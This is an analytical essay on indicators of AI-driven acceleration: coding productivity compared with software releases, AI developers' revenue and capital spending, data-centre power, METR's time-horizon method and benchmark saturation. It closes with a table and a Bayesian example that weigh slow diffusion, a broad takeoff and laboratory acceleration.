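Programming is a good place to look for early effects of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) chose it for *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* because AI's abilities are most advanced there and regulation barely restricts its use.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages applied to the same programmers, each release would now take about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3).

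Some of the extra code may be wasted, and some may improve existing programs without leading to a new release. People also still have to decide what to build, check it and find users, and these steps have not sped up nearly as much. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan describes the same pattern at companies where AI writes almost all the code. They release software moderately faster, but the benefits for users are unclear.

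Narayanan expects AI research to follow this pattern as companies automate more of it. People would keep doing the work between the automated tasks, which is hard to hand over because it is hard to specify. The comparison is a good reason to discount the laboratories' self-reported figures, most of which measure activity. It is weaker as a forecast, because a laboratory can use a better training method without finding customers for it. Narayanan also warns that scientific progress, unlike productivity, becomes clear only in retrospect. If he is right, even the researchers might be late to recognise an acceleration.

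### Revenue, spending and electricity

Developers' revenue shows what people will pay for AI, but the leading companies are private and publish no regular accounts. Sherwood News put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times put it above $40 billion by mid-August 2026. On 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Growth of about 75 percent in under seven weeks is hard to believe, so the last two figures may use different definitions, or one may be wrong. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

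Taken at face value, the two companies' sales come to about 0.1 percent of the world's roughly $120 trillion output. If sales grew two- to fourfold a year, the range Christiano guessed, they would reach 10 percent of today's output in three to seven years. Revenue is therefore an earlier sign of a broad takeoff than total output, but only if the growth continues.

Capital spending is better documented, because public companies have to report it every quarter. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The planned spending covers warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Nvidia's sales to data centres, which were $89 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July, are a closer measure of spending on AI.

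Epoch AI's researchers locate large data centres in satellite images and estimate their power from building permits and visible cooling equipment. In September 2026 they ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Running at that power all year, it would use 8.3 terawatt-hours.

Official figures for electricity lag much further behind. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, published in December 2024, estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. Colossus 2 alone could now use almost 5 percent as much electricity as all American data centres did in 2023.

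The existence of a data centre does not show whether its chips serve customers or internal research, but revenue could help distinguish the two. If a company's computing power tripled while its sales stayed flat, it would probably be using more of its chips for itself. But sales per chip could also fall because competition had lowered prices. Investment does not distinguish the two uses either, because investors would fund the same data centres whether they expected a research breakthrough or millions of customers.

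### When models outgrow the tests

Public tests could reveal rapid progress in released models even if nobody had adopted the models, but the tests become unreliable once models are too capable for their tasks. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons on 8 May 2026, about two months after evaluating it. METR estimated the model's time horizon to be "at least 16 hours" and states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

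METR has people complete each task to establish how long it takes, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. A simple version is

p = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b),

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a skilled person t hours, H is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H, the chance is one half. Solving for H gives

H = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/b).

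Suppose a test has five 16-hour tasks and nothing longer, and the model completes four. Then p/(1 − p) is 4, so H is 64 hours if b is 1 and 256 hours if b is 0.5. If the model had completed only three, H would be 24 hours with b at 1. If it had completed all five, these tasks would put no upper limit on H. METR fits a curve to many more tasks, but its estimates near the top of the range also depend on a few long tasks and on the curve's assumed shape. In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling and lowered recent estimates by up to 20 percent.

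Longer tasks would fix this, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one. By then, those tasks might also be too easy for a new model.

Other tests have reached their limits too. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that a better model could hardly score higher. The software around a model can matter as much as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, ARC Prize scored Astra at 62.7 percent with its standard software and at 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing context.

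Evaluators can instead give AI one long real-world project and study how it goes. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is the only practical method for very long tasks, partly because of cost, but the results are hard to compare. In May 2026 Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system from one prompt for about $917. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the records of the run. Outsiders could not tell how much the agents had done without help, or whether they had copied an existing system.

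### Which indicators separate the possibilities

The table compares three hypotheses. Under slow diffusion, capable AI is on sale, research is not accelerating sharply, and society takes decades to adapt. Under a broad takeoff, AI transforms research and the economy together within years. Under laboratory acceleration, AI greatly speeds up research inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changes slowly.

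| Indicator | Slow diffusion | Broad takeoff | Laboratory acceleration | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | Rises over many years | Rises quickly to most firms | Rises over many years | Broad takeoff from the others |
| Productivity and output | Growth close to normal | Growth far above normal | Close to normal until late | Broad takeoff from the others |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Gradual decline | Steep decline that spreads to other ages | Gradual decline | Broad takeoff from the others, weakly |
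| Software releases and downloads | Lag behind coding activity | Rise with coding activity | Lag behind coding activity | Broad takeoff from the others |
| Developers' revenue | Growth slows while sales are small | Keeps multiplying | May lag behind computing power | Broad takeoff, after several years |
| Capital spending, data centres and electricity | Rise while investors stay hopeful | Rise | Rise | Almost nothing in the short run |
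| Scores of released models | Steady gains | Faster and faster gains | Steady gains, then unexpected jumps | Slow diffusion from the others, if the tests still work |
| Measured pace of research inside laboratories | Modest speed-up | Large speed-up | Large speed-up | Slow diffusion from the others |

Economic indicators are mostly useful for testing whether a broad takeoff is happening. Suppose someone starts by giving slow diffusion, a broad takeoff and laboratory acceleration a one-third chance each. She thinks productivity growth near 2 percent has an 80 percent chance under slow diffusion, 10 percent under a broad takeoff and 80 percent under laboratory acceleration. After seeing such growth, she should give the broad takeoff about 6 percent and each of the others about 47 percent. The figures are invented, but with any similar choice, ordinary growth is strong evidence against a broad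 takeoff and doesn't help distinguish between the other two.

There is much less evidence that could separate those two. On Epoch AI's index of public tests, the best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026, close to the trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from public data that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

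METR, which had access to Anthropic's records, came to a different view. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published in November 2026, METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Such an acceleration need not start a runaway loop, so METR and Naam could both be right. But METR used confidential data and Anthropic's internal index of capability instead of Epoch AI's public one, so other researchers cannot repeat the calculation.
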